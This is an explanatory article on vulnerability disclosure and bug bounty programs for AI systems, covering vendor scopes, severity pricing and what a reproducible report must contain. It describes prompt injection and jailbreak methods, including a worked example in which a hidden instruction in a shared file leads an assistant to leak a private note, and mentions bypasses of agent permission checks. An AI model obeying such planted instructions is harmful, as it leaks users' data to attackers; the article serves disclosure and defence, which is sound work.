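# Vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties for AI systems, and the proof a report must give

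## How do disclosure programs work, and why are AI systems hard to fit into them?

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security weakness to the company or project that can fix it. A company that wants reports from outsiders publishes a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), with a channel for reports and rules on what people may test. A bug bounty program is a VDP that also pays for valid reports. Some bounties are open to everyone and others only to selected researchers, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explains in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, its order to federal agencies to publish disclosure policies.

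People who find a vulnerability usually tell the vendor first and agree with it on when to make the finding public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such cases since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. AI companies adopted these arrangements from conventional software.

### The life of an ordinary report

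CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides disclosure into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A 2023 case involving curl, a free data-transfer program included in many other products, went from report to publication in eleven days.

Jay Satiro discovered that curl could write data past the end of a block of memory when it connected through a SOCKS5 proxy, a kind of intermediary server. Such a write can crash a program or do worse. His report, *CVE-2023-38545* (raysatiro, 2023), lists four conditions for the fault: curl had to let the proxy look up the destination's address, curl's buffer had to be smaller than about 65 kilobytes, the proxy's first reply had to come late, and the attacker had to supply a destination name longer than the buffer. A malicious website could supply that name through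 an ordinary redirect.

Programs usually ask for a proof of concept, a working demonstration that the weakness exists. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain describe the ideal report as a minimal proof of concept with a write-up of the issue and an assessment of its impact. They also want vendors to require researchers to exploit a weakness only as far as needed to confirm it.

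The report from raysatiro reached curl on Saturday, 30 September 2023, through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programs. It then went through triage, the first check of whether a report is real, in scope, new and serious. Curl's maintainer, Stenberg (2023), in *[Daniel's week] October 6, 2023*, wrote that it did not take long to tell this report from the usual "gold digger" submissions. Triage staff check that a report is new because bounty programs commonly pay only the first person to report a given bug.

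The curl team rated the severity as high, and the maintainer called it the worst security problem in curl for a long time in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023). A severity rating helps a vendor decide how quickly to act, and in many bounty programs it also sets the price. The repair was small. From version 8.4.0 curl returns an error when the name is too long, and the developers added a test that recreates the scenario. Satiro, who had written the patch himself, received 4,660 US dollars, the largest curl bounty up to then, as *How I made a heap overflow in curl* records. On 11 October the project published the new version together with an advisory and a CVE number, an identifier from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. After that, users had to install the update. (Curl no longer pays: according to a developer's post, *AI bug bounty in 2026*, Stenberg ended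 the payments in January 2026.)

Reproduction was all the proof the report needed. Anyone who sets up the four conditions gets the overflow, or an error message if they use version 8.4.0. The reporter could specify even the awkward condition, the slow proxy, and the reviewer could set it up.

### The failures that AI systems add

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots run on language models, which produce text. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line.

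Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text. For example, a visitor to a shop's customer-service bot might get it to ignore the shop's instructions and write limericks. In indirect injection, the text is inside content that the model reads on someone else's behalf. If a user asks an assistant to summarize an email, a line hidden in the email could make it end the summary with a fact about penguins, and the user may not know where the fact came from. The same method could make an agent send a message or delete a file.

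A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a chatbot that normally declines to write insults might write one if the user presents the request as a game. The person working around the rules is the user, who is usually the only one to see the result.

Many AI failures involve no attacker. A translation tool that keeps turning "the doctor" into a man and "the nurse" into a woman may break its vendor's policy on bias during ordinary use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "flaw" for the widest class of problems, which it defines as any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition covers every security vulnerability as well as problems like the translation tool's bias, which few security teams would call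 a vulnerability.

### Four properties that disturb the process

The first difficulty is that outputs vary between runs. A language model computes probabilities for what comes next, and most products pick from the likely options partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal once and the forbidden answer a minute later. Google began paying for reports on its generative AI products in October 2023, and its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes how this variation affected reviewers. They sometimes could not reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. When an attempt failed, they could not tell whether they had made a mistake, whether the report was wrong, or whether the behaviour "just happens about once every hundred times".

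A reviewer who tries to reproduce a chatbot's reported behaviour ten times and never sees it has learned very little about whether the report is true. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of not seeing it in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a hundred, that chance is about 90% for ten attempts and still about 37% for a hundred. A curl reviewer who followed the instructions and saw no overflow, by contrast, would have had good reason to doubt the report.

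An AI system's behaviour also depends on much more than the text the reporter typed. Most products put a system prompt before the conversation, containing vendor instructions that users do not normally see. Earlier turns of the conversation also affect the response, and some assistants keep a memory of past sessions. A reviewer who pastes the reported text into a fresh account is therefore testing it under different conditions. Google lists system prompts and attacks that span several turns among its complications, and adds that closely related models can respond differently in ways that are not obvious.

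Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to act on a report, they need to know the model's name and version, the access channel and the user's location. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, come in several versions and modes, and people use them through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box.

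Third, hosted models change without a visible version number. A reviewer can install the affected release of curl years later, but a hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can retune it or rewrite its system prompt without telling anyone outside. Google found that an issue "may disappear and reappear as training context changes". A reviewer who cannot reproduce a report may therefore be testing a later system than the reporter used, and a vendor cannot be sure that an update repaired a failure just because the failure stopped appearing afterward.

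The last property is that the bug can be repaired directly. The curl developers changed one decision in the code and wrote a test to guard that change. No single line of code causes a jailbreak. The vendor can retrain the model or add filters and then show that the reported wording no longer works, but a paraphrase may still get through. Google wrote that the number of possible jailbreaks for a given model may be infinite and that complete mitigation may be infeasible. An OpenAI policy quoted in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) similarly describes problems in the model as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

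That also makes it harder to decide who should be paid a bounty. Google's rule is "first reporter wins", so someone must decide whether two reports describe the same bug. This is fairly easy for curl, because two reports are duplicates if one patch fixes both. Two differently worded jailbreaks may have no patch to compare, and Google cited this difficulty as one reason for excluding jailbreaks when its program launched.

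In its program's first year, Google still received over 140 reports on generative AI, paid out more than $50,000, and took some mitigating action on about one report in six. Google says that rate is close to the one across all its bounty programs. The rate for AI reports would probably have been a little lower if the program had not excluded jailbreaks, which include some of the hardest cases.

### Does AI need its own rules?

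People in the field disagree about how much of this calls for new rules. On one view, only the violated security property matters. If an attacker can read another customer's data, the vendor has a vulnerability, whether the attacker used a malformed database query or a sentence hidden in an email. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (2021), Grotto and Dempsey argued for applying existing vulnerability disclosure policies to machine learning. Much of current practice fits this view. Piao and colleagues found that when policies define an AI vulnerability by the security goal it breaks, such as data access or authorization, they accept it 91% of the time. Of the 33 bounty programs with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities, 20 pay the same for them as for other vulnerabilities. The maker of the code editor Cursor has patched a prompt injection that let an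 attacker run arbitrary code, although its disclosure policy does not mention AI.

The opposing view is that AI flaws need a disclosure process of their own. A model follows rules that it inferred from data and that nobody wrote down, and some of its failures fall outside anything that traditional security covers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee) makes this case on the ground that machine learning presents its own challenges. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release. He and his co-authors raise a more practical problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Security channels often exclude jailbreaks, so a vendor's safe harbor, its promise not to take legal action against testing within its rules, may not cover the people who look for them. Some vendors have moved toward separate programs. In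 March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that security channels miss many AI failures. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving vendors in their sample, but 5% of vendors accepted such issues as vulnerabilities. The database relies heavily on media coverage, and journalists notice an offensive chatbot more readily than a quiet data leak, so the 41% probably overstates how common these failures are. Defenders of the first view can also reply that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of abusive letters, a comparison that Piao and colleagues use themselves.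 On this reading, the public now expects vendors to prevent more harm, and a security team may be the wrong group to meet that expectation.

A middle position is to keep the existing disclosure process but accept more kinds of flaws. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts every kind of flaw but produces standardized, machine-readable reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes it as mirroring long-standing systems for software vulnerabilities. CISA and its partner agencies included no AI-specific rules in their July 2026 guide.

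The outcome-based view seems right about what should count as a security vulnerability, particularly for agents, which can act on a bad output. But it doesn't help reviewers reproduce the vulnerability. A prompt injection that leaks a user's mail once in a hundred attempts is a security violation by any definition, yet a reviewer will probably see nothing in the first ten tries. So even a vendor that wants no new categories for AI may need new rules about evidence.

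### How common the programs are

The best count of existing programs comes from the same USENIX Security 2026 study by Piao and colleagues. They merged product lists from nine of Gartner's AI-related market research categories into a list of 264 companies. The categories include model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through search engines, on the company's own site and in the standard *security.txt* files that websites use to publish security contacts. They read policies up to August 2025.

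They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure program without payment, and the remaining 21 companies offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI issues anywhere in their policies. The results varied widely by type of company. Among model providers, 48% mentioned AI issues and 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms that had no channel.

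The first mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Policy changes on AI stayed rare until 2023, when seven companies made them. At least twenty did so in 2024.

Silence in a policy does not mean refusal, as the Cursor case shows, and the researchers could not see the terms of the ten invitation-only bounties. They may also have missed some channels, though a less patient reporter would presumably have missed them too. The Gartner lists favour established products, and a preliminary look at smaller vendors suggests that they have not yet begun to address AI in their policies. Some of the findings are already out of date. In August 2025 OpenAI was among eight vendors that sent AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel, and seven months later it opened its paid safety program.

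## Which AI failures do programs accept, and which do they turn away?

Most programs that mention AI accept a failure if an attacker can use it against somebody else. They usually turn away failures in which a user only gets the model to produce bad text.

An assistant that can read a user's mailbox and send messages might be asked to summarize a stranger's email, follow an instruction hidden in it, and forward the user's tax return from last year to the stranger. Many programs would pay for a report of that failure. If the user instead persuades the assistant to write a cruel poem about a colleague, most programs would direct the reporter to a feedback form, even though the vendor's usage policy may well forbid the poem.

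### A victim's data and the user's own session

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* governed reports on its AI products until October 2025. Under these rules, Google accepted prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets. It excluded content that researchers produced in their own session, including jailbreaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. It accepted reports of a model repeating its training data only if the text was sensitive and not public.

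In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program with a single set of rules and reward tables (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google counts an issue as AI-related when interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of it. The accepted attacks include changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment, and extracting a model's parameters. Phishing qualifies only if the attacker can plant web page code that persists and reaches other users on a Google-branded site that carries no warning about user-generated content.

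Press accounts disagree about whether Google's new rules cover prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says it is out of scope, along with jailbreaks, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it as an accepted vulnerability. Both are probably half right, because Google sorts reports by what the attack achieves, and prompt injection is a method that can achieve different things. An injection that deletes a victim's documents falls under changes to the victim's data, while one that makes a chatbot swear at the person who typed it is a content issue.

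Microsoft applies the same test in its *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026. The program excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on users other than the attacker, and cases where the model only appears to run code. For example, a researcher might ask Copilot to list the files on its server and get a convincing but made-up list of folder names and dates. A screenshot of the list would look like evidence of a serious break-in, even though no files had leaked.

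OpenAI runs two public programs. Its security bounty takes conventional vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. The program's 2024 rules on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounty programs, excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had an additional, directly verifiable security impact on a service in scope. Rewards have since become much higher. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reported that critical findings in core products earn up to $30,000 before bonuses and exceptional ones up to $100,000.

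The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 covers text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers an OpenAI agent that performs a forbidden action on the company's own website at scale, other harmful agent actions if the reporter can show plausible and material harm, and ways around account suspensions and anti-automation controls. The program excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them. Staff from the security and safety teams triage the reports and may move them between the security and safety bounty programs.

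The May 2026 version of Anthropic's public HackerOne program covers vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report to a separate email address. This rule sorts reports by the affected component rather than by the victim, but the results for agents are similar. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs certain commands, and a way to bypass that request counts as a vulnerability. (Anthropic is working on a broader fix for these bypasses and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix covers them.) Users can also turn on a mode that lets Claude Code edit files without asking. If other software on the machine then executes an edited file, Anthropic holds the user responsible and does not count this as a vulnerability in its product.

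Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs 0DIN, a program that covers other companies' products. 0DIN's *Program Scope* includes the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft's Copilot. For these apps, 0DIN asks whether an attacker can read data, change data or execute commands through the app without authorization. Attacks that affect only what the model writes go in a separate category for models. 0DIN may therefore buy a jailbreak that a vendor's public bounty excludes.

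The "own session" rule has an exception for attacks that harm the vendor. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of model outputs that return proprietary information related to reasoning, and Google accepts reports of model parameter theft. An attacker can do either in a private conversation without touching another user's account. System prompts get less protection. Microsoft does not consider their extraction a vulnerability, and Google's earlier rules accepted it only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

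| Program | Accepted AI failures | Main AI exclusions | Where excluded reports go | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (scope 2024, rewards November 2026) | Failures with a verifiable security impact on a service in scope | Jailbreaks and other content issues | A form for model behaviour | $100,000 base, $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, content-policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | Private campaigns for some jailbreaks; security reports move to the security bounty | No amount in the announcement |
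| Google AI program (October 2025) | Changes to a victim's account or data, data leaks, model theft, persistent manipulation | Jailbreaks, alignment and other content issues | Feedback function inside each product | $20,000 base, $30,000 with multipliers |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty (April 2026) | Injection and other attacks with a security impact on other users | Content issues, system prompt leaks, invented code execution | Microsoft's security portal, under "AI derived harm" | $30,000; $8,000 in the AI-specific categories |
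| Anthropic public program (May 2026) | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code, including Claude Code's permission checks | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | A dedicated email address | No maximum in the policy text |
| 0DIN app category (undated) | Unauthorized reading, writing or execution through an app | Attacks that affect only the model's output | 0DIN's own category for models | $15,000 |

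### Severity and price

A report can be in scope and still earn little, because programs usually pay by severity. Microsoft has published the most detailed severity scale for AI. Microsoft (2023) added three AI categories to the scale it already used for other products. The current version has two security categories, one for attacks that manipulate a model's response and one for attacks that infer hidden information from its responses.

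A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything (a zero-click attack). If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to Important. In the mailbox example, the leak would be Critical if the assistant processed each new email automatically and forwarded the tax return, but Important if it did so only after the user opened a link in the email. Microsoft lists influence over the output as a separate kind of impact, which would cover a hidden line that only adds an odd fact to someone's summary.

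The severity of an attack that infers information depends on how confidential the information is. Working out whether a particular confidential record was in the training data is Moderate, and reconstructing the record itself is Important. Building a working copy of a confidential model from its answers ranks higher, as Critical.

Companies rate similar flaws differently. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, gives a Moderate rating to flaws that let attackers steal other users' data from a model. Microsoft rates the extraction of other users' confidential inputs one step higher, as Important. Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays nothing for flaws rated below Moderate, so the rating can decide whether a reporter is paid.

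Microsoft's awards also depend on report quality. A Critical vulnerability in either AI-specific category earns $8,000 with a high-quality report and $2,000 with a poor one. Microsoft pays the same for cross-site scripting, an old and common web weakness that lets an attacker run code in a site visitor's browser. A high-quality report of a Critical code injection earns $30,000. Since Microsoft pays the highest award for which a submission qualifies, a researcher who can turn a prompt injection into code execution has good reason to prove the code execution too.

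0DIN's prices rise in a similar order. It pays $1,000 to $5,000 for unauthorized reading through an app, $2,500 to $7,500 for writing and $5,000 to $15,000 for execution. Google pays the most for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini apps. The base reward for these attacks is up to $20,000, compared with $15,000 for leaking sensitive data. The old abuse program paid at most $13,337.

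Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what an ordinary report earns. Google's first-year payments for AI bugs averaged roughly $360 per report received. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report. The invited researchers were presumably better than average, so the gap doesn't show that Google became more generous. In October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn put the company's total for AI issues at just over $430,000. If that total includes the Tokyo event, most of the money was awarded for those few days of work.

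OpenAI's advertised rewards have risen fastest. *Security on the path to AGI* reports an earlier increase in the maximum for exceptional security findings, from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026, OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings, and added bonuses for good reports and for loyal reporters. Pogorelec describes all of these as changes to the security bounty, so someone who hijacks an agent may have a financial reason to care which of OpenAI's two teams takes the report.

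Of the 33 programs whose payouts Piao and colleagues compared, 20 paid the same for AI bugs as for other bugs. Nine paid more for AI bugs than for most conventional bugs of comparable severity, and four paid less. The nine often classed their AI products as core assets. The researchers suggest that the operators of the other four may consider AI bugs less impactful or easier to find. None of the 33 programs offered more for an AI issue than for its most severe conventional vulnerabilities.

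### What the wider industry accepts

The five organizations in the table are larger or more specialized than most vendors. Piao and colleagues read the policies of all 48 vendors in their sample that mentioned AI, and counted how often each kind of failure appeared as in scope or out of scope. The results fit the line described above fairly well:

- Prompt injection was in scope 10 times and out of scope 4 times.
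- Model extraction, which means copying a model or its parameters, was in scope 9 times and out of scope once.
- Jailbreaking was in scope 3 times and out of scope 8 times.
- Harmful or insecure output was in scope 10 times and out of scope 12 times.
- Hallucination was in scope once and out of scope 6 times.

No vendor's policy excluded unauthorized access to data (9 mentions) or broken authorization (8 mentions). Policies listed data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, as in scope 6 times and out of scope once.

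These numbers are small, and they count statements in policies rather than reports that vendors received or paid for. Large and small vendors count equally, and 115 vendors in the sample had a reporting channel but said nothing about AI. Some of those 115 host their policies on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, where the submission form offers categories for language-model vulnerabilities. A reporter can select "prompt injection" there without any assurance that the vendor accepts it.

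The ten acceptances for harmful output probably overstate how many vendors want to hear about offensive text, because Piao and colleagues put harmful and insecure output in one row. Insecure output can mean that an application runs text from a model without checking it, so that a product description written by a chatbot executes as code in a shopper's browser. Most security teams would recognize this as their job, and Glean, which makes AI search tools for companies, lists it as in scope.

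Piao and colleagues found that the travel site Skyscanner invites researchers to test its AI for bias and gives them an example query to start with. The travel company Priceline reviews AI reports case by case and pays for issues that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way". Seven vendors rejected AI reports entirely, though one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary.

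The study covers policies up to August 2025, and several important ones have changed since. Google's AI program and OpenAI's safety bounty both opened after that date. In September 2025, Microsoft removed the model manipulation category from the Copilot award table. At the time of the study, GitHub sent AI issues to a separate unpaid channel. It has since split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

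Google narrowed access on 1 October 2026, when its open-source program stopped taking product vulnerability reports because of a rise in automated submissions that were mostly invalid. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes the company as directing researchers to its other programs in the meantime, so its AI program may now receive some of those reports.

OpenAI's safety bounty is the clearest move toward a wider scope, since it offers rewards for reports of hijacked agents even when the hijacking does not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. However, the public programs of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still exclude jailbreaks, like the eight programs in the study that exclude them.

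### The reasons vendors give

Piao and colleagues also recorded why vendors exclude AI failures. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact. Seven regarded the reported behaviour as expected. Skyscanner, for example, calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two said no patch was possible.

The impact reason is easiest to defend for text that the user could have found or written anyway. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Google's earlier rules excluded answers to harmful questions when the answers were already online. On this view, a failure matters to the extent that the model adds to what a person can already do. If a chatbot explains how to pick a simple lock and the same explanation is in a library book, the vendor learns very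 little from the report.

That reasoning doesn't hold when the text itself is dangerous, and vendors recognize this. Microsoft's classification includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content when it gives information that is not readily available to the public. In a private program, OpenAI (2026) pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, meaning one that works across many forbidden questions. In these cases the dangerous output appears in the attacker's own session, but the possible victims are people who have never used the product.

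Reproducibility is a more practical objection. A vendor cannot do much with a screenshot of one strange answer, for the reasons Google gave after its first year. Kotsovinos and Flynn argue that in-product feedback suits content problems better because it automatically captures the user's context and the model version, which safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. This is a good argument about the form of a report, but a less convincing reason not to pay, since a bounty program can ask for the same information. Microsoft already asks Copilot reporters for a conversation ID, which they can get by typing a short command into the chat.

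Only two vendors gave "there is nothing to patch" as a reason for turning reports away, though the argument gets much attention. One was OpenAI, whose rules on Bugcrowd sent such reports to a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model.

The argument has some force. When an email hijacks an assistant, the vendor can often change the software around the model, for instance by making the assistant ask the user before it sends an attachment, such as a tax return, to a new address. The model may be as easy to fool as before, but the user can stop the file from being sent. No comparable step stops a model from writing a cruel poem, and a filter strict enough to catch every version may also block harmless satire.

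But bounty programs have paid for problems without a direct fix before. Google's abuse program covered abuse risks, which the company described as "often inherent to product features". One of its examples was a technique for raising a business's rating on Google Maps with a large volume of fake reviews. Google can't solve this by removing reviews from Maps, and the rules acknowledged that such features need protections against misuse at scale. The company still offered up to $13,337. Piao and colleagues cite the "inherent" phrase as a typical reason for excluding content failures, but Google used it to describe problems that its program accepted.

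Vendors also disagree about fixability more than their exclusions suggest. OpenAI's safety bounty may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A content failure with an obvious repair, such as a missing filter in one language, could therefore be eligible. OpenAI decides case by case, so reporters can't know beforehand whether their finding will qualify.

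### Do the exclusions miss the failures that matter?

Critics of narrow scope can cite public incident data. Piao and colleagues linked 320 of 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxicity made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%. Together these categories account for 41% of the incidents, but only one vendor in twenty accepts them in its disclosure program.

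The technical categories that vendors favour account for smaller shares of the incidents. Security attacks and a lack of capability or robustness together account for 29%, which overstates the share of attacks because a system can lack robustness without anyone attacking it. Privacy problems account for 11%. Model theft and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misjudge them, account for less than a tenth, although Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give them considerable space in their policies. Piao and colleagues think programs probably accept model extraction by 9 to 1 because copying a model's parameters threatens the vendor's property.

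The incidents also cluster around a few companies. OpenAI accounts for about a fifth of all company mentions in the data and 26% of those for misinformation. OpenAI also called content issues "strictly out of scope". Google appears most often in discrimination cases, with 23% of the mentions. These shares partly reflect how many people use the products and how closely reporters watch them, and the data include no usage figures for a fair comparison.

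A larger problem is that the database depends on news coverage, while vendors fix some vulnerabilities quietly and some attackers go undetected. If 50 assistants had leaked mail last year and 45 of the leaks went unnoticed, the database would contain at most five. The true share of content failures could therefore be far below 41%, and nobody can correct the figure without knowing how many security failures stayed hidden.

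Even an accurate count would not settle which failures a bounty should pay for. A bounty pays strangers to find problems the vendor does not know about. Journalists and annoyed customers already find offensive outputs without payment, and a vendor that offered $500 for each one would receive a huge number of them. A hidden instruction that empties a mailbox is much harder to find by accident, so it makes more sense to pay someone to look for it. I expect most security teams would defend their scope with this argument, and the incident data do not refute it.

 

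The defence works less well for failures that take skill to demonstrate. Showing that a travel assistant recommends cheaper hotels to people with certain surnames takes many paired queries, and a customer would never notice it from a single conversation. Skyscanner's example query suggests that a program can handle this by having the vendor choose the test, so that different researchers' results are comparable. Google reported in 2024 that academics and bug hunters consistently wanted a wider scope, including jailbreaks, and it planned grants for selected researchers to study them. The program it opened a year later still excluded jailbreaks.

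Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content failures through dedicated reporting channels and usage monitoring, and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They do not ask vendors to include these failures in their bounties. Microsoft comes fairly close to the tracking they recommend. It takes content reports through the same portal as security reports and classifies them as in or out of scope for investigation, in categories that range from hate speech to unfair treatment of demographic groups. It does not rate their severity, and the Copilot bounty excludes them, so Microsoft investigates in-scope reports but pays no bounty for them.

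Separate channels work only if the reporter can tell which company should receive the report. Microsoft asks people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in Copilot and traces it to an OpenAI model would then have to report it to OpenAI, whose public bounties exclude jailbreaks. Customers of smaller vendors may not know whose model they are using. Piao and colleagues want those vendors either to forward relevant reports to the model's developer or to name the AI services they depend on and link to the right disclosure policy.

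## What must a report contain for someone else to reproduce the failure?

A reviewer can check a report on an AI system by repeating the reporter's test or by finding the original session in the vendor's records. Repeating the test was enough for the curl bug. But an AI system's outputs can vary between runs, so a reporter should supply what the reviewer needs for both checks.

Suppose a company sells an office assistant called Heron that can read a user's documents and comment on them. A researcher opens two test accounts, one for the victim and one for the attacker. In the victim account she saves a private note containing a random string, PLUM-7731-KETTLE. From the attacker account she shares a picnic rota with an instruction hidden in it. She then logs in as the victim and asks Heron to summarize the rota. Heron writes the summary, opens the private note and posts the string as a comment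 on the rota, where the attacker account can read it.

### Written steps and exact prompts

Written steps are the most widely requested item. Anthropic pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the bug, and if two people report the same bug, it pays for the first report it can fully reproduce. Across its products, Microsoft asks for steps that work on a fresh install, along with any special configuration.

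For a hosted assistant, the nearest equivalent to a fresh install is a new account with no history. Repeating the steps there often reveals something the reporter had forgotten. For example, the reporter may have told Heron last month to post comments without asking first. A reviewer who doesn't know about that setting will see a confirmation box and no leak.

Steps alone don't show that the failure happened, because the reporter may be mistaken or may have invented them. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for the people who triage Chrome bugs, warns that reports written partly or entirely by AI are often nonsense, and that the useful ones bury vital information in excess text. It lists bogus references as a warning sign, such as a claim that the bug resembles a particular CVE. A long and confident write-up is therefore weak evidence that a bug exists. Anthropic may close theoretical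 reports written by AI, and it requires reporters to validate every finding and supply a working proof of concept.

The steps should include each prompt exactly as the reporter entered it, because a model may respond differently to "Summarize this" and "what does this say?" even though they mean nearly the same thing to a person. Pasted text is better than a screenshot because a reviewer who retypes a prompt from an image can lose line breaks or invisible characters. The reviewer also needs the earlier turns of the conversation. If the researcher had typed PLUM-7731-KETTLE earlier in the chat, Heron could have copied it from there without opening the note.

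Even a complete set of prompts leaves out the vendor's system prompt and anything the assistant retrieved from memory. A reviewer at the vendor may be able to look these up, but someone at another company probably can't.

Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, a guide from its Security Response Center, describes a better proof of concept as minimized (stripped of anything unnecessary), automatic where possible, and reliable "within a reasonable period of time". Minimizing is straightforward for most software, where a line of code that does nothing can be removed, but in a prompt to a language model, a sentence that looks irrelevant may affect how often the attack works. A careful reporter would therefore retest after each cut and send the original version along with the short one.

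### The file the model read

The researcher's prompt to Heron was an ordinary request for a summary. The attack was in the rota, so the reviewer needs the rota itself, in its original format.

A screenshot of the file won't show the instruction the attacker hid from human readers. Copying the visible text or printing the document to a PDF may also drop comments, metadata or white text on a white background. Web pages can be edited by their owners, and some sites serve different content to different visitors, so a reporter should save the page as the assistant received it, if possible, instead of sending only a link.

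The original file lets the vendor rerun the test and later check a fix against the same input, but it doesn't restore the state of the victim's account. Heron may have found the private note because the account held only three documents, and the reviewer's test account may hold three hundred.

The file also doesn't prove that the hidden instruction caused the leak. The researcher can test this with a second copy of the rota that lacks only the instruction. If Heron posts the string when tested with either copy, the product has a different bug, perhaps a feature that attaches "related notes" to shared documents. The vendor would want to know about that too, but blocking hidden instructions would not fix it.

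Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all ask for proof-of-concept material, but none of them lists the document or web page that the model read. Google comes closest in the February 2025 version of its general bounty rules, which give an APK file (the package that installs an Android app) as an example of useful output. Reporters should include the input file in the proof of concept and label it clearly, because a reviewer who asks an AI assistant to summarize the attachment might trigger the attack.

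### Screen recordings

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists screen recordings, scripts and screenshots among what reporters should be prepared to provide "at a minimum". They appear in a single item that ends with "etc.", so Anthropic probably doesn't expect every report to contain all three.

Google accepts a video as reproduction output, but for a cross-site scripting bug it prefers a short link to a working demonstration to a video explaining the consequences. Microsoft accepts screenshots and videos but prefers more detailed output, such as the log from a debugger (a tool for examining a running program).

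Microsoft's staff have not always followed that preference. Lynn Miyashita of Microsoft told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that a proof of concept could be a video, screenshots or just written steps. But when the vulnerability analyst Will Dormann once sent the company a clear description of a bug with supporting screenshots, staff replied that they could not proceed without a video. Connor Jones wrote in The Register that Dormann objected because the video would only show him typing commands.

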